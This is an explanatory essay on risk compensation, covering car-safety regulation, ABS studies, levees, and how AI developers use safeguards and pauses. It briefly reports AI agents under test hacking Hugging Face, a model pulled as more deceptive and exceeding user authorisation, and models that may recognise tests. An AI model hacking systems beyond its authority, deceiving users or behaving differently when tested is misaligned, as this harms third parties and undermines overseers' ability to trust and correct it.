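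The owner can measure the harm the valve causes much more confidently than the harm it prevents. Twenty factories with the original valve would together see about four mistaken openings a year, so the owner would soon know that rate quite well. Without the valves, the same factories would have only one burst in 500 years. If the true burst rate for each factory is once in 5,000 years instead of 10,000, the original valve prevents 90,000 dollars of harm a year and is worth having after all. An owner who looks only at recent records will see the valve's mistakes and none of its benefits, and may remove a valve that was worth keeping.

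If a single burst would kill people or bankrupt the company, the owner might reasonably accept losing an average of 15,000 dollars a year to make one less likely, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. She should still try the three sensors first, and check that they don't share a weakness, such as being in a pipe where the same residue could clog them all.

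## Safeguards that lead people to take more risk

Installing a valve that never fails may not make a factory safer if the owner responds by running the tank at a higher pressure. Sagan calls this overcompensation when an organisation does it, and researchers who study individuals call it risk compensation. This behaviour contradicts the fourth premise of the better-than-nothing argument, that a safeguard doesn't lead people to expose themselves to more of the risk.

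The expected-harm formula gives the point at which extra exposure cancels the protection. Suppose a safeguard cuts the accident rate per use by a share *r*, and people use the protected thing *m* times as much as they would have without the safeguard. If accidents are as severe as before,

harm with the safeguard / harm without it = *m* × (1 − *r*)

Total harm stays the same when this equals 1, which happens at

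*m* = 1 / (1 − *r*)

| Cut in the accident rate per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 times |
| 60 percent | 2.5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

Weak safeguards are the easiest to cancel, especially if people overestimate them. A cyclist might buy a lock that prevents 10 percent of thefts, believe that it prevents 90 percent, and start parking in the street twice as often. His expected loss then rises by 80 percent. (Dukhovni's ban on presenting unchecked encryption as the full kind guards against a similar mistake.)

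*m* is the ratio of actual use to what use would have been without the safeguard, not to use before it. Suppose engineers cut a road's accident risk per trip by 60 percent, and traffic then grows to 2.5 times its old level. The number of accidents doesn't change, so the work looks useless. But if traffic would have doubled anyway, *m* is only 1.25, and the road has half as many accidents as it would have had without the work.

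The extra activity that a safeguard encourages can also be worth having. If a climber buys a better rope and then tries harder routes until she is in as much danger as before, she has still gained better climbing. The extra risk is harder to defend when it falls on somebody else.

### Peltzman's claim about safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results, and the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

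His explanation was that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. If a crash is less likely to kill the driver, he can go faster at the same risk to himself. The summary of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". That is a much weaker claim than saying the rules saved nobody. The difference is easier to see with a measure of compensation:

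compensation = 1 − (harm actually prevented / harm the safeguard would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour)

Suppose 10,000 people a year die on the roads, 8,000 in cars and 2,000 on foot. New equipment would save a quarter of those in cars, or 2,000 people, if everyone drove as before. But drivers become a little careless and have 10 percent more crashes of every kind, so 6,600 people die in cars and 2,200 on foot. The equipment still saves 1,200 lives rather than 2,000, so compensation is 40 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if crashes rose by 25 percent. Even at 40 percent, though, 200 more pedestrians die each year, and the equipment doesn't protect them.

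Deaths outside the car were central to the dispute. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, notes that several researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars, while Peltzman thought extra deaths among other road users had offset these reductions. Both could be true, so a study that counts only deaths among people in cars can't refute Peltzman.

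Later economists who studied the overall effect did not find the full compensation that Peltzman had reported. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct effect of the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

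According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some compensation (less careful driving in safer cars), but they used aggregate data. National totals can't show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who became less careful. For example, if the number of young drivers rises while cars are getting safer, the extra crashes can look like compensation.

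### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing drivers who do the same job in different cars. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a German study of anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The study used ABS to test risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay close to it. If he was right, ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run, because it doesn't change how much risk drivers will accept.

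Researchers studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some taxis had anti-lock brakes (ABS) and the rest had ordinary brakes, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis*. The car website AutoSpies reports that drivers with ABS took more risks, and that the difference in collision rates was not statistically significant.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove full compensation, because a useful reduction in accidents can easily go undetected. Suppose two equal groups of taxis have 60 accidents with ordinary brakes and 50 with ABS, a reduction of 17 percent. If the brakes made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of ten or more over a third of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant.

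A study for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, found no sign that antilock brakes (ABS) led drivers to take more risk. Researchers lent drivers six cars fitted with instruments for two months at a time, with ABS working for only one of them. The type of brake made no significant difference to speed, steering, following distance or overtaking. But a small study can miss a small change, and a month may be too short for drivers to adapt. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, road deaths fell sharply and took 18 months to return to their earlier trend. Wilde attributed this to drivers being more careful until the new rule felt familiar.

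A disappointing safety record can have causes other than compensation. A car that stops faster is less likely to hit the car in front but may be more likely to be hit from behind, even if its driver is as careful as ever. In Britain, TRL, a transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with ABS. It suggested that many drivers could not benefit from the system, perhaps because younger men were better able to exert the force it needed.

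### Who compensates, and for what

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safeguard lead people to change their behaviour. People probably take more risk in response to a safeguard when they notice the protection and gain a lot by taking risks. A driver can feel better brakes every time he stops sharply but may never think about his steering column.

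*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One and estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them. This is evidence that people can take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of a safeguard, but it comes from people whose careers depend on going faster than everyone else.

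In a study of ordinary cycling (Schleinitz, 2018), participants wore a helmet on 56 percent of their trips, and more often on longer ones. Wearing a helmet had no significant effect on speed after the researchers allowed for trip length, type of bicycle, age and gender. They suggest that people wear helmets on trips where they expect to ride fast, so a simple comparison of speeds with and without helmets could make it look as if helmets lead people to ride faster. Speed is only one kind of risk, and helmeted cyclists could still have taken more chances at junctions.

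### Building behind a levee

The American geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that people who rely on flood walls and levees build more on flood plains, so a flood too big for these defences does more damage. This became known as the levee effect.

Suppose a hundred houses stand beside a river. An ordinary flood comes about once in ten years and does $20,000 of damage to each house, and an extreme flood comes about once in a hundred years and does $100,000. Each house then has an expected loss of $3,000 a year. A levee that stops only the ordinary floods reduces this to $1,000, so the town would have to grow to three hundred houses beside the river before its total expected loss was as high as it was without the levee.

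With 300 houses, the town's average loss is back to 300,000 dollars a year, but an extreme flood now costs 30 million dollars instead of 10 million. The residents have exchanged frequent small losses for rare large ones. They are unlikely to notice, because any given 30-year period has about a 74 percent chance of passing without an extreme flood.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the planning scholar Raymond Burby used the city as an example of what he called the safe development paradox. He argued that federal levees and flood insurance had encouraged people to build on low-lying land, and that this building made the disaster worse.

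A levee is to blame only for the part of that building that would not have happened without it. Governments tend to build levees where towns are already growing, so counting houses before and after exaggerates the effect. It is better to compare growth behind the levee with growth on similar land that has no levee. The effect on safety also depends on where the new residents would otherwise have lived. A family is safer behind a levee than on an unprotected flood plain, but not safer than on a hill.

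### Safeguards as grounds for going ahead

Levees make building on a flood plain more attractive, but people can build there without them. Some organisations, however, won't start a risky activity until they have a safeguard. Suppose a laboratory will run a dangerous experiment only if it has a filter that stops 90 percent of leaks. Without the filter there would be no experiment and no leaks, so installing it increases the expected harm. The leaks that the filter stops don't justify installing it, but the laboratory can still justify it if the experiment is valuable enough, or if a careless rival would otherwise run the experiment with no filter.

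AI companies have adopted policies of this type. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys certain highly capable models. It also said early work on safeguards would help it "safely unlock the benefits" of such models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safeguards fall behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment but kept its existing safeguards.

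One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that tests often could not show whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

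Anthropic's main argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

Whether a pause would raise the total risk depends on how much of the work moves to competitors. If their work is three times as risky as the careful company's, a pause raises the total risk only if they take up more than a third of the work that the company gives up. The share has to be larger if the company's progress normally pushes competitors to go faster. The argument also assumes that the company will go on being more careful than its competitors, and each competitor could assume the same about itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI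 has a similar exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't increase the overall risk.

### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point out that the pledge was less firm than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to announce that it had reached a threshold, since the announcement could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

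Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have meant publicly breaking a promise. Now Anthropic can say in a published report that the risk is too high and explain why it is going ahead. But they prefer this to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, partly because its new reports also cover models that only its own staff use. They warn that Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress.

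Other critics were harsher. The newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

Anthropic has since narrowed its promise to delay. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it instead relies heavily on the argument that its competitors create the risk anyway, its board and a trust that helps govern the company must both approve.

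The company is now close to meeting the first condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and didn't think its newest released model had reached the threshold. The second condition will be much harder to meet. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with such a small lead will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up.

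### Documents, delays and proposed limits

OpenAI took a different approach after AI agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any run that trains their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

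OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet requiring them. It said new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigor of aircraft or nuclear engineering. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage from training to public release, and said these requirements were slowing releases.

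A review is more convincing if it sometimes stops a project. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September and then cancelled the release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous but popular.

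Anthropic has also slowed down without a formal duty to. According to Mathur, it delayed the first stage of training for its next major model from November to January and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws to slow development but rejects a complete stop, because he thinks that AI's benefits are large and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 30 November, OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common rules. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the rules, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει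 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Some critics think safeguards help AI companies expand. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* reports that a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of using safety as an image strategy to attract investors, employees and the public. Amodei agrees that many people joined because of the company's responsible practices, but he says this pushed competitors to copy those practices. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the safer practices spread faster than the extra development they help fund.

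### What the records would have to show

To tell whether a safeguard reduces harm or only permits more activity, people need records of both use and accidents, and an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Record of use | Record of harm | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer cars | Distance driven, speed and following distance | Deaths inside and outside the car | Similar drivers in cars without the equipment |
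| Levee | Number and value of houses behind it, by year | Losses in floods that exceed it | Growth on similar land without a levee |
| AI safeguards | Training runs, number of agents and what they can access | Incidents and near misses, including during training | What competitors do when one company delays |

A town can count new houses every year instead of waiting a century to learn whether its levee has made things worse. If the number of houses approaches three times what it would have been without the levee, the levee has almost stopped reducing the average loss, even if there has been no flood.

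When an organisation uses a safeguard as grounds for going ahead, somebody also has to record what standard the organisation set in advance, how often projects failed to meet it, and whether the organisation then changed the project or the standard. Such records would have shown NASA's standard changing, since NASA kept accepting more damage to the O-rings. A review that never refuses a project may still be useful, because engineers may fix problems before they submit their projects, but there should then be a record of the fixes.

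Some of these records exist for AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that the company met a target for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards nearly three months early. This is evidence that the company is getting better at testing the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much more work the company does because it has them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the level of risk and lists reasons the assessment might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

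Outsiders need enough access to check such claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
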